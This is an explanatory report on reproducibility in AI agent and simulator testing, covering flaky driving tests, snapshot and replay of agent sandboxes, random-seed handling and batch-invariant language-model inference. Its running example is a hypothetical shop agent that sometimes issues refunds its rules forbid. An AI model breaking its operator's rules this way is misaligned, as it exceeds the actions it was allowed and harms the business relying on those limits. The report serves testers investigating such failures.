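For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second brakes at 5 metres per second squared. At each step, a simple simulator first reduces the car's speed and then moves it at the new speed. The car stops after 9.5 metres with steps of 0.1 seconds and after 9.75 metres with steps of 0.05 seconds. It would hit a pedestrian standing 9.6 metres ahead only with the shorter steps, so when the step length depends on the computer's speed, the outcome does too.

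A fixed time step removes this problem, but others remain. The operating system schedules the engine's tasks, and the schedule can change from run to run. Even the order in which numbers are added can matter, because computers round their results. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Chance and colleagues stress that rounding is repeatable, and that results vary only if something else changes the order. The order can change when a graphics processor splits work into parallel parts, or when there are small delays as one part of the processor fetches data from memory attached to another.

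Pedestrians in CARLA find their way with a search program. If two routes look equally good, the choice may depend on the internal order of a list, which an unnoticed software change can alter. The image may also lag behind the simulated world when the engine draws it between two physics updates, and a driving system that relies on cameras will then react to a slightly outdated scene.

To measure the variation, Chance and colleagues sent cars and pedestrians along fixed routes at a T-junction, with no AI system driving. They used a fixed time step of 0.05 seconds and repeated each of six tests 1,000 times, while other programs kept the computer's processors up to 95% busy. They calculated the standard deviation of each car's or pedestrian's position around its average path, at the moment in the test when it was largest. They considered up to 1 cm acceptable.

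| Test | Largest deviation overall | Largest deviation before any collision, at 75% load or less |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| A car hits a pedestrian | 59 cm | Under a billionth of a cm |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | Under a billionth of a cm | Under a billionth of a cm |

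Collisions that involved a car had the largest effect. About five seconds after one car hit the pedestrian, the path of the other car also began to vary, although that car had touched nothing. Chance and colleagues recommend ending a test at the first collision and keeping the computer at most 75% busy. Ending at the first collision is sensible for finding out whether a crash happens, but it rules out studying what the driving system does afterwards.

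Rare deviations are easy to miss. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three were off by more than 10 cm. If such runs occur 0.3% of the time, a tester who repeats the test only 100 times has a 74% chance of seeing none.

The study is less clear about what caused the variation, though Chance and colleagues suspect the scheduling of tasks. Giving the simulator priority over other programs reduced the variation on a busy computer, but not to the level of an idle one. Binding the simulator to a single processor core gave only a 2% improvement. In earlier trials, several settings meant to make Unreal Engine more deterministic had made no significant difference. These figures come from one computer and an old version of CARLA, so they are a poor guide to how much another set-up will vary.

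Load also affects comparisons. Suppose a tester compares two versions of a driving system in CARLA, and the new version needs more computing power. If the driving system shares a computer with the simulator, the new version may also change how the simulated cars move. The two forks then differ in more than the named change, which breaks premise 2, and repeating the runs will not correct this.

### Flaky driving tests

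Software engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails even though nothing has changed. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, looked for flaky tests in five set-ups on two open-source driving simulators. The share of tests that gave noticeably different measurements when repeated ranged from 4% in some set-ups to 68% in others. The share with an inconsistent verdict reached 74% in some set-ups. Repeating the tests also changed how many failures the search for dangerous situations appeared to have found.

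Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) studied the simulators CARLA and MetaDrive in *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments*. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) summarizes the study, saying that about a third of the scenarios run in CARLA were potentially flaky, and mentions faults in the simulator and the rendering engine as causes. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports a lower rate of flakiness, 1% to 5%, depending on what counted as a failure.

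Part of this spread may come from how close the tests are to the pass/fail threshold. Suppose a test fails if a car passes within 1 metre of a cyclist, and the distance varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 cm. A car that passes at 1.5 metres on average will practically never fail. A car that averages 1.005 metres will fail about 31% of the time if the distances are normally distributed. The same simulator can therefore produce few flaky tests or many.

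The 2022 study discarded its flaky tests, and *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) notes that researchers have proposed few other remedies. Discarding flaky tests is convenient but tends to remove near misses, which are often the most interesting cases. The 2025 study discusses running tests on two simulators and trusting the results more when they match. A failure that occurs in both is less likely to be a quirk of one simulator, although both can have the same flaw.

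### Shrinking a failing test when runs differ

Flaky tests are especially troublesome for delta debugging, a method of finding the part of a long test that triggers a failure. A program removes part of the test, such as the first half, and runs the rest. If the failure still occurs, the program leaves that part out and tries to cut more. Otherwise it puts some back. It normally decides after a single run, so with a flaky test it may discard something essential or keep something irrelevant.

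Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, adapted the method and tried it on two systems whose test results vary for different reasons. The first was a program by the lift manufacturer Orona that decides which lift answers each call. Its tests covered full days of traffic with 3,105 to 6,558 passengers. The lift simulator is deterministic, but results vary because the program searches for good assignments partly at random.

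The other system was the Leo Rover, a small robot that a neural network steers from camera images around three simulated racing circuits. Here most of the variation comes from the simulator and the software that passes messages between the robot's parts. If a steering command arrives 40 milliseconds late, a robot moving at half a metre per second travels another 2 cm before receiving it. The next image is slightly different, so the network sends a slightly different command, and the paths of repeated runs drift apart.

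The basic version of the method runs each shortened test 30 times. It keeps a cut only if the shortened test fails at least about as often as the original, with the same kind of failure. A faster version usually accepts a cut after one run that reproduces the failure. It does the 30 runs only when a run does not reproduce the failure or when it needs to confirm a result. A third version also looks for calm moments to start from, such as when all the lifts are standing still.

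Valle and colleagues ran each version ten times on six lift tests and three circuits, for a total of 270 runs. The faster version had a lower median running time on all nine tests, but the difference was statistically significant on only three. Starting from calm moments helped in some lift tests, added about 43 minutes in another, and made no significant difference for the robot.

More surprisingly, the shortened tests reproduced the failure more often than the originals. With the faster version, the median was 100% on two of the robot's circuits and above 80% on the third. Valle and colleagues suggest that a long run includes more chance events that could lead the system away from the failure. For instance, if a run has a 2% chance per minute of drifting onto a harmless path, only 30% of runs reach a failure at minute 60, but 90% reach one at minute five. The selection rule may also contribute,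 since it rejects cuts that make the failure significantly rarer but accepts cuts that make it more common.

A test that fails nearly every time is much easier to debug, but it differs from the original test. The robot's shortened test starts the rover partway round the circuit with the position and heading from the original run, which are only part of the original state. Its failure rate is also weak evidence of how often the robot would fail on the full circuit. If a tester cut the lamp-shop conversation down to the angry message and got forbidden refunds in nine runs out of ten, the rate in full conversations would still be three in ten.

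Fixing the lift program's seed would make the original test repeat exactly, because the lift simulator is deterministic. But removing a passenger also removes the random draws the program used for that passenger's call. Unless each call has its own random stream, every later assignment would use different draws, just as one delivery estimate changed which payment failed in the lamp shop.

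## Saving and reloading a state, and what the saved copy leaves out

Premise 1 of the argument from repetition requires the restored state to match the original in everything that affects what happens next. To return to the middle of a run, a tester can either load a snapshot or replay the recorded actions from the beginning. Both methods can fail to restore parts of the original state, and they tend to leave out different parts.

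### Two ways back to the same moment

Suppose that after the agent's sixth tool call, the lamp-shop customer threatens to complain. To return to that moment with a snapshot, the tester has to save the shop's state at that point, before knowing whether the run will be worth studying.

To re-execute, the tester starts a fresh shop and carries out the six recorded calls in order, without a language model. This needs only the list of actions, which most tests record, so it also works for old runs whose state nobody saved. *CompAct-Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents carry on after a summary replaces their earlier messages, rebuilds the states of its coding tasks this way.

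Re-execution takes longer the further into the run the tester wants to go. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured how long it takes on coding tasks from SWE-bench, using a search program that kept sending the agent back to earlier points to try something else. The agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its commands cannot affect the rest of the computer. Each run had about 26 saves and 28 returns.

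| Method | Time per save | Time per return |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the files and re-execute the commands | 0.3 s, once per run | 14.2 s |
| Snapshot of a whole virtual machine (E2B, an existing sandbox) | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
| Snapshot of the changes only (DeltaBox) | 0.011 s | 0.002 s |

At these speeds, the returns in one run take more than six minutes with re-execution. With E2B, saves and returns together take about 40 seconds. DeltaBox's returns take about a twentieth of a second, and it saves while the agent waits for the language model. Re-executing commands took only half of the 14.2 seconds. Restarting the agent's software and reloading its indexes took most of the rest.

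A search program that returns to saved states thousands of times needs fast snapshots. A tester who wants 200 forks of one lamp-shop conversation could accept 14 seconds each, or about 47 minutes in total. For finding causes, the accuracy of the restored state matters more than speed.

### How each method goes wrong

Repeating the same actions in a fresh environment recreates the original state only if the environment starts out exactly as the original did and every action has the same effect as before. A command that installs the latest version of a program may install a newer one the second time, and a payment that went through the first time may fail by chance.

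*AndroidFlux* (2026), which tests whether agents that operate a phone can recover from mistakes, tried to recreate 80 faulty states by re-executing the recorded actions in an emulator up to the agent's first mistake. This reached the original state in 65 cases. The other 15 failed, often because the original run had started with changes left over from earlier tasks. Those states were rebuilt by hand and saved as snapshots.

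Checking the list of actions is not enough to catch such problems. TRACE, a collection of agent runs in AppWorld, rebuilds 590 mid-run states by re-executing recorded code. It labels each state with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from data that almost certainly changes if the data changes. *Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?* (2026) notes that the hash covers the task, the step and the code, but not the state that the code produced, so matching hashes don't show that the states match. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no sign that the states differed, but nobody had measured whether they matched.

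Snapshots avoid repeating the actions, but they may be incomplete. Many tools save only files, although a running program also keeps information in memory. Dong and colleagues describe what happens when a tester restores one without the other. Restoring only the files leaves the program with contents in memory that no longer exist on disk, and restoring only the program leaves it working with files that have changed since the snapshot. In the lamp shop, a server that keeps recent orders in memory could still show a refund after the tester restored the database to a point before the refund.

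A restore can also fail without warning. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into AppWorld, the program kept using the databases it already held in memory and reported no error. They noticed only because they compared the restored contents with the saved ones. After they cleared the databases from memory, all 25 restored copies in a small trial gave identical results.

Both methods can fail if the software changes between saving and resuming, because new code may not be able to read the old saved state or may handle the recorded events differently. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends testing for this by interrupting a run, updating the code and then resuming. A test that resumes with the same version will not reveal these problems.

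### Sandboxes with an undo function

Several recent systems let an agent return to an earlier state after a mistake, and testers can use the same feature to fork a run. These systems differ in how much of the state they save.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the messages so far and the files in the agent's working directory each time the agent calls its language model. If the agent gets stuck, it can choose an earlier point to return to and write itself a note about what went wrong. AgentRewind then starts a new process and restores the earlier files. It takes the model's earlier answers and the tools' earlier results from the log, so it doesn't carry out any action twice.

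On 82 engineering tasks, the language model GPT-5.4 succeeded 62.2% of the time without a function for restoring its earlier messages and files, and 87.8% with it. When Zhuang and colleagues restored only the messages, success fell to 43.9%, lower than without restoring anything. The agent's message history then ended before the abandoned attempt, but its files still contained the results of that attempt.

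AgentRewind does not restore programs running outside the working directory, and it restores the directory itself only partly. It leaves files that hold secrets as they are, deletes temporary files, and loses empty directories and most file permissions. If the working directory is itself a code repository, its version history stays as the agent left it, which affected two of the 82 tasks. These gaps may not matter much when an agent only has to finish a job, but a tester comparing two forks would have to make sure that neither depended on anything AgentRewind fails to restore.

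DeltaBox saves running programs as well as files. It is fast because, on average, only about 12% of the memory and 0.005% of the files change from one step to the next. It keeps the files in layers. To save them, it freezes the top layer and adds an empty one above it for new changes. To go back, it selects an earlier stack of layers. It saves the memory by making a frozen duplicate of the agent's process, and restores it by starting a new process from that duplicate. The new process gets no instructions until the matching files are in place. *Planarian* also saves both processes and files, using an existing Linux tool for the processes and, for the files, a file system that stores only changed blocks.

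DeltaBox can also combine loading snapshots with repeating steps. With an optional setting, it skips the snapshot after steps that only read files, which made up 77% of the steps in a typical run. To return to such a step, it loads the last full snapshot and repeats the reading steps that followed. This is sensible because repeating a search through unchanged files takes little work and does no harm.

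Even DeltaBox's snapshots leave out the core of the operating system, which keeps the clock, and any files outside the directory that DeltaBox manages. A simulated shop with a 30-day refund period would therefore still use the present date after a restore. Dong and colleagues report that DeltaBox passed all 61 of their correctness checks, but those checks cover the file system and don't measure how often a restored agent run agrees with the original.

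### Effects outside the sandbox

Restoring a snapshot does not undo effects outside the sandbox, such as an email that has reached someone's inbox, a payment at a real bank or a record in another company's database. It may make matters worse, because it removes the agent's own record of having acted. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that requests a new password from a service, is restored to a point before the request and asks again, so the service has issued two passwords.

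Some repeated requests are harmless, such as downloading the same file again. Services can also recognise and ignore exact duplicates, but this is less reliable with language models. *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that a model may word the request slightly differently the second time, so the service treats it as new. The same survey found that only 27 of the 435 works it covered offered any way to return to an earlier state, so researchers have studied the problem very little.

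An interrupted request is even harder to handle, because the agent can't tell whether the service carried it out. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises distinguishing such requests from those that certainly failed, since automatically retrying both will duplicate some effects. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes another remedy, a system called Crab that gives a restored agent the stored responses to actions it had already completed, so the agent does not repeat them.

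Effects outside the sandbox spoil comparisons between forks. Suppose the lamp shop sends its refunds to a payment company's practice server. If the first fork issues a refund there, the second fork starts with that refund already on record, even though the shop's snapshot is perfect. The tester can avoid this by moving the payment server into the sandbox and saving it with everything else, or by giving each fork its own practice account.

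### Identical snapshots that led to different runs

A saved copy can also leave out the position of a random stream, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp studied. This omission is much harder to notice than the ones described so far.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp used AgentCE-Bench, a test in which an agent fills hidden slots in a grid by calling tools, and wrote their own program to save and restore the test's state. They replaced the agent with a fixed script that contained the correct answers, so no language model could add variation. To check a snapshot, they restored five copies of it and compared the copies' hashes. With random tool failures switched off, the copies matched in all 144 checks. The check also detected all 45 small changes they made on purpose, such as altering one cell of the grid.

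They then made each tool call fail at random with a probability of 0.05 or 0.20. After a failure, the script retried, up to ten times per slot. They chose 24 states, covering six subject areas, short and long tasks, and points one third and two thirds of the way through. For each state, they compared the rest of the original run (the live run) with a run from a restored snapshot. They counted the two as diverging if different calls failed or if the final saved states differed.

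In the main version of the experiment, each state had its own seed, and the restored process started from the same seed as the live run.

| Comparison | States that diverged at failure rate 0.05 | States that diverged at failure rate 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Live run and a complete new run with the same seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Live run and a run from a re-executed state | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Live run and a run from a restored snapshot | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
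| Five restored copies with one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Live run and a restored snapshot with the stream position saved | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The toy generator from the lamp shop can show what went wrong. With seed 7, the second and eleventh payments fail. Suppose the tester takes the snapshot after three draws, so the next payment to fail in the live run is the eighth after the snapshot. If the snapshot doesn't include the generator's position, a process restored with seed 7 starts again at the first draw, 6, and its second payment fails.

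All five restored copies make the same mistake of starting again at 6, so the second payment fails in each of them, and comparing the copies with one another doesn't reveal the mistake. A tester has to compare them with something that did not come from the snapshot, such as the live run. Re-execution would also work, because repeating the earlier actions uses up the same three draws.

Setting the seed made the error harder to notice, because the restored copies were wrong but all agreed with each other. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored the copies without a seed, each copy had different failures, and the five disagreed in 17 of the 24 states at the lower failure rate and 22 at the higher. A tester who compared those copies would have seen that something was wrong.

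The restored runs matched the live run little more often than unrelated runs would have, so the matches are not evidence of partial success. At a failure rate of 0.05, two unrelated streams give the same result for one call with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Over seven calls, about the average number left in these runs, they match throughout with probability 0.905⁷, or about 50%. Pakhomov and Nijkamp calculated that unrelated streams would diverge in about 45% of their states at the lower failure rate and 84% at the higher. The restored runs diverged in 38% and 83%.

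A tester could not have detected the snapshots' flaws from the final grade either. The grade was the same in all 24 states under every condition, because the script retried each call until it succeeded. Even at the higher failure rate, the probability of ten failures in a row is only about one in ten million.

A language model might react differently to a failed call. In the lamp shop, if a card refund failed, the agent might try the PayPal account instead, and then the stream position would affect whether it broke the rule. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test this, since their experiment did not use a model.

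Pakhomov and Nijkamp also ran the experiment with the benchmark's own single seed for all the states, and the restored runs diverged in 18 and 24 of the 24 states. These higher figures are less informative because, with one seed, the 24 live runs contained only four different patterns of failures. The researchers disclose that they chose the separate-seed version as their main result after seeing both, which is not much of a worry because that choice made the problem look smaller. The experiment covers only one benchmark and a snapshot program they wrote themselves.

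Saving the stream position removed the observable divergences, but this does not prove that the snapshot was complete. The benchmark normally runs several tasks at once on one shared stream, so another task could use draws after the restore, and the saved position would then not be enough.

A snapshot of a whole process, like those in DeltaBox, should include the random number generator's position automatically if the generator is part of that process. Every fork from the snapshot then gets the same chance events, so 100 forks sample the environment's randomness only once. A tester who wants independent runs has to give each fork a new seed after restoring it.

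### An audit of 71 recorded failures

Re-execution did not have this problem in the experiment, because the benchmark was simple and the seed was known. Testers working from old recordings may not know how the original software handled its seed. Liu and Lu faced this difficulty with 71 failed runs in AppWorld, all produced by a 2024 version of the language model GPT-4o.

The researchers re-executed each run's recorded code in two ways. One used the declared settings, which seeded the random number generator with 123 at the start. The other also reset the generator to 123 before every interaction. They tried each method twice per run and accepted a replay as faithful only if both attempts matched the original in printed output, database changes, and the grader's verdict and count of passed tests. They then relaxed these requirements.

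| What had to match | Accepted with the declared settings | Accepted with the generator reset each time |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, databases and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Databases and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

One run exceeded the time limit under both methods, so its final state remains unknown.

Most of the difference between 42 and 68 comes from logins. When an agent logs in to an AppWorld app, the app gives it a token with a randomly chosen expiry time. If the generator restarts before every interaction, repeated logins can draw the same expiry time and produce the same token. Otherwise the tokens usually differ. Of the 30 runs with at least two logins, the declared settings reproduced one and the resets reproduced 27. Both methods reproduced all 41 runs with at most one login. The original software may therefore have reset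 its generator too, but Liu and Lu stress that they have not established this.

With the declared settings, 25 runs failed the strictest test because the printed expiry times differed. When Liu and Lu let the rest of the recorded code run anyway, 24 of them ended with the right databases and the right verdict. The gap between the two methods shrank from 26 runs to four. In those four, the cases mentioned earlier, rows in the phone app's database differed, so differences in how the software recorded its changes don't fully explain the gap.

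The right count depends on what the tester does next. For checking whether the recorded code still leads to the same verdict, it is 70. If a language model will continue from the middle of the run, the printed text also matters, because the model reads it and may respond to a different expiry time. Ignoring such differences makes more runs usable, but nobody has shown that doing so is safe for a live agent.

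Even the strictest test missed a difference in one long run, with 65 interactions and 20 logins. The run passed under both methods, and the rows of the two final databases matched, but the methods had left the apps' random generators in different states. As a result, the same request later made the apps store different password reset codes. The response did not contain the code, so the difference appeared only in the database rows for Spotify and Gmail. If an agent then read the code from its email, the two transcripts would differ from that point on.

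The login tokens described earlier come from the same run. The tokens were all identical with the resets, so logging out cancelled the first one too. With the declared settings they differed, and the first token still worked after the logout.

To confirm the explanation, Liu and Lu controlled which token each replay used to log out. When both replays used the first token, both apps rejected it afterwards. When both used a different token, both apps still accepted the first one, though only one of the two planned repetitions of this test finished. The result therefore depended on whether the token used to log out was the same as the one checked afterwards.

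A tester who exports the databases after grading may compare the wrong ones. In the version of AppWorld that Liu and Lu used, the grader can redirect the program from the databases that the agent changed to the ones the task started with. Exporting after grading would have reduced the accepted replays from 42 to 35 with the declared settings, and from 68 to 58 with the resets. The agent's databases were still intact, and Liu and Lu got the right export in all ten cases affected under the resets by keeping track of them.

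Liu and Lu also replayed 12 runs from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, another test of tool use, and found no differences. They had picked the runs to cover different tools, and most of the calls were simple file operations, so the result is weak evidence of how common such problems are.

### What a restoration check must name

A restoration check measures how often runs from a restored state agree with the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want testers to decide in advance how much agreement they need and to count restorations that fail outright. Otherwise a tester could leave out the difficult cases and report a high agreement rate for the rest. Checking only a few states also leaves the rate uncertain. The 24 states were not a random sample, but even if they had been, finding no divergence in any of them would be compatible with a true divergence rate of up to 14%.

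A rate of agreement means little unless the tester says what was compared. *Trace2Eval* (2026) rebuilds coding agents' working environments from records of real use when no complete copy of the original exists. It re-executes the recorded tool calls, and a language model scores how well each result agrees with the recorded one. Comparing the results helps find the step where a reconstruction goes wrong, but it can't detect differences that none of the recorded calls revealed.

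A tester who controls the simulator can run stricter checks. *ChemWorld* (2026), a simulated chemistry laboratory, repeats the full list of attempted actions and requires every observation, event and reward to match exactly. It also saves the state of the generator that adds noise to its measurements. If an experiment fails partway and the simulator undoes it, the simulator also restores the generator's earlier state, so the failed attempt does not change later measurements.

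The tester also has to state when the comparison was made, such as right after loading or at the end of the run but before grading, because runs can differ in the middle and still match at the end. In the experiment with random failures, for example, the script filled in the grid correctly no matter which calls had failed.

Finally, testers should state which later actions a check of a saved copy is meant to cover. Liu and Lu show why with two copies of a simulated file system, one complete and one missing the record of which directory the agent was in. Both copies passed the benchmark's comparison of visible files. When the next command created a file, it appeared in the right directory in the complete copy but in the top directory in the other. The incomplete copy would have been good enough for an agent that never created a file in its current directory.

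In the lamp shop, the tester could save the state just after the threat, then run a fixed script in the original shop. The script might look up the customer's other orders, attempt several payments, refund one order to the card, log out and then try an old login token. The tester would restore the snapshot in a new process, run the same script there, and compare the two runs on every response, the databases before grading and the positions of the random streams. If everything matches, the tester has good reason to trust forks in which the agent does these things. If an agent in a fork does something else, such as changing a delivery address, the tester should add that action to the script and run the check again.

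## Why the same model answers the same input differently

In the snapshot experiments described above, Pakhomov and Nijkamp used a fixed script instead of an agent. With a language model as the agent, a tester can restore the lamp shop perfectly and still get a different run. Part of this variation is deliberate, and testers can often control it. The rest comes from rounding in the computers that run the model and persists at temperature 0.

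### Sampling and temperature

The deliberate variation comes from the random choice of each token. Before each choice, the software raises each candidate token's probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the lamp-shop agent's decision is again a single token, with a probability of 0.3 for "refund" and 0.7 for "refuse". At temperature 1, these probabilities don't change. At 0.5, the software squares them to get 0.09 and 0.49, then rescales them to add up to 1, which makes the probability of "refund" about 0.16. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, "refuse".

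Temperature 0 therefore removes the deliberate randomness but also changes the agent's behaviour. In this example, the forbidden refunds disappear, so the tester can't investigate them. If customers will deal with the agent at temperature 1, the tester should run it at 1 too and fix the seed of the generator that picks the tokens. The same seed gives the same picks as long as the model's probabilities are the same each time, which they often aren't.

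### Rounding and the order of addition

As in the driving simulators, rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, suppose a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 1000, 4, 4 and 4 from left to right. Each time it adds a 4, it rounds 1004 back to 1000, so the total is 1000. If it adds the first two numbers and the last two separately, it gets 1000 and 8, and it rounds their sum, 1008, to 1010.

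Language models are prone to such differences because they usually run at low precision. BF16, a common number format, keeps two to three decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, adding the two small numbers first gives about 1.008, but starting with 1 and adding each small number in turn gives exactly 1. In FP32, which keeps about seven digits, both orders give the same result.

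### How other requests affect the sum

Rounding is repeatable, so something else must change the order of addition. Yuan and colleagues repeat a common explanation that graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most language models, split the work among many cores. If a GPU added up the cores' results in the order they finished, the total could vary from run to run.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) rejects this explanation and attributes the differences to variation in how many requests the server processes at once. The company multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time. Some GPU programs do add results in the order they arrive, but the ones that generate a language model's text normally don't.

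Servers group requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch to make better use of the GPU. A large batch provides enough work for each core to calculate whole sums by itself. When the batch is small, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then combine the parts. In the toy example, one core that adds all four numbers gets 1000, while two cores that add two numbers each and then combine their results get 1010.

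The server is deterministic in that the same set of requests always gives the same answers. But each user controls only some of the requests in a batch, and on a public service the rest come from other users. A tester with a private server can have the same problem if, for example, they start 100 forks at once, because the forks share batches with one another and the batches shrink as forks finish.

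*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of load in SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models. With no random sampling, changing only the load altered the model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%.

They also describe another way the order of addition can change, which is particularly relevant to forks. The software reads a prompt many tokens at a time but writes the answer one token at a time, and it may group the additions differently in the two cases. In the original lamp-shop run, the agent wrote its messages token by token, and the server may have stored the intermediate results. In a fork, the same messages arrive as finished text, and the server reads them together. The fork may therefore start from slightly different numbers even if nobody else is using the server.

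### From a near-tie to a different run

Most rounding differences have no visible effect at temperature 0, because the most probable token stays the most probable. The exceptions occur when the top tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model answered the same question on two set-ups. On one, the most probable next token was "know", at 49.75%, with "have" at 43.91%. On the other, it was "have", at 46.65%, with "know" at 46.64%.

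With a fixed seed at a higher temperature, the answer can change even without a near-tie. Suppose rounding moves the probability of "refund" from 0.300 to 0.302, and the software picks "refund" if a random number between 0 and 1 is below that probability. The choice changes only if the number falls between 0.300 and 0.302, which happens 0.2% of the time. If every token in a 1,000-token answer had the same risk, at least one would change in about 86% of answers.

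Thinking Machines Lab tested how much a model's answers vary at temperature 0. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights 1,000 times, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, which were all identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Of the 1,000 answers, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

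Both continuations are correct, and few readers would care which one they got. But the model builds on what it has already written, so the texts continued to differ, and later near-ties split them further. The most common of the 80 texts appeared only 78 times, so two completions picked at random would have matched less than 8% of the time.

A changed word can have larger consequences for an agent. If the lamp-shop agent apologises in one run and asks a question in another, the simulated customer will reply differently, and the agent will base its next decision on a different conversation. If the change affects a tool call, the database may differ too. Even if each call to the model had only a 1% chance of leading to a different action, a 50-call run would have a 39% chance of departing from the original.

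### Making the result independent of the batch

Thinking Machines Lab addressed this by rewriting some of the model's kernels, the small GPU programs that each carry out one operation, to make them batch-invariant. *CoRun* (2026) defines a kernel as batch-invariant if a request gets the same output whatever else is in the batch and wherever the request sits in it. Most operations treat each number separately and already meet this condition. The three kinds that add up long lists of numbers need changes.

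**Normalisation** rescales a list of numbers by their typical size, which is calculated from the sum of their squares. The batch-invariant version always computes the whole sum on one core, even when the batch is so small that other cores are idle.

**Matrix multiplication** normally has many variants, and the software chooses one to suit the batch size. The batch-invariant version uses the same variant for every size and was about 20% slower than the standard GPU library in Thinking Machines Lab's tests.

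**Attention** relates each new token to all the earlier ones, so its sums grow with the conversation and would take a single core too long. The usual method divides the earlier tokens evenly among the available cores. With 1,000 earlier tokens and four cores, each core gets 250. If the batch changes and only two cores are available, each gets 500, which changes the order of addition. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the parts instead of their number. For example, if each part holds up to 256 tokens, the 1,000 tokens always split into three full parts and one of 232, however many cores are available.

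For attention, the software must also put the stored and new tokens into a single arrangement before it starts adding. Suppose it works in blocks of 32 tokens and has 80 stored tokens and 48 new ones. If it handles them separately, it needs three blocks for the stored tokens and two for the new ones. If it handles all 128 together, it needs four blocks, which changes how the additions are grouped. Using one arrangement throughout gives the same sums whether the server reads a conversation all at once or builds it up token by token. This also removes the difference between a fork and the original run.

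With the new kernels, all 1,000 completions of the Feynman prompt were identical. The company tested their speed separately, using a smaller Qwen3 model on one GPU to generate 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. The standard software took 26 seconds, and the first batch-invariant version took 55. An improved attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds. The company had not put much effort into making the kernels faster.

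### Support in serving software

SGLang added a deterministic mode within two weeks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the mode builds on Thinking Machines Lab's kernels. According to SGLang's current documentation, *Deterministic Inference*, the mode is off by default and also works above temperature 0, where the same seed always gives the same response. The lamp shop's tester could run 100 forks with 100 different seeds to measure how often the agent fails, then repeat any single fork exactly.

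vLLM, another popular serving program, has a similar mode, which is still in beta. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists dozens of models that its developers have checked, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama and OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models. The mode runs on many GPUs from NVIDIA and AMD and on some Intel hardware. Models outside the list may also work, but a tester would have to check them, for example by sending the same prompt alone and in batches of different sizes.

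Both modes are still slow. Xin and colleagues ran two models spread over four GPUs and found that each token took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long in SGLang's deterministic mode as in its standard mode, depending on the load. In vLLM, each token took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long. *BlockLock* (2026), which tested smaller models with batches of four, also found that vLLM's deterministic mode more than doubled the time.

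Another drawback is that one request can slow down all the others. *LLM-42* (2026) reports tests in which a single request that needed a deterministic answer forced the whole batch onto slower kernels, and the server's output fell by 56%. It suggests that this may be why people use deterministic modes mainly for debugging and verification. A public service with many paying customers probably can't accept the delay, but it may be acceptable to a tester who runs a few hundred forks overnight to debug an agent's failure.

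Newer designs try to reduce the slowdown. Xin and colleagues point out that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results vary because of how the software chooses between them. Their system, Detent, keeps the fast kernels and holds constant the few choices that would otherwise depend on the batch. After they tuned it for the load, each token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as in standard mode. *BlockLock* instead keeps the shape of the batch constant so that the software doesn't switch kernels, and reports an average slowdown of 5.4% to 6.9%. Both sets of figures come from the systems' own developers.

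### Different hardware

Even with a batch-invariant kernel, a different GPU or software version may give a different result, as Thinking Machines Lab notes. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) proposes kernels that perform exactly the same arithmetic on every type of GPU. When a model is too large for one GPU, the software splits its sums across several, and *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* explains that changing the number of GPUs can also change the output, even at temperature 0. A laboratory that shares its lamp shop test with another laboratory therefore can't expect the same transcripts, even if both use the same model and batch-invariant kernels.

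*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., NeurIPS) measured how much such differences matter. Four models were run at temperature 0 on 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. The table gives the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across the set-ups, in percentage points, on two sets of mathematics problems.

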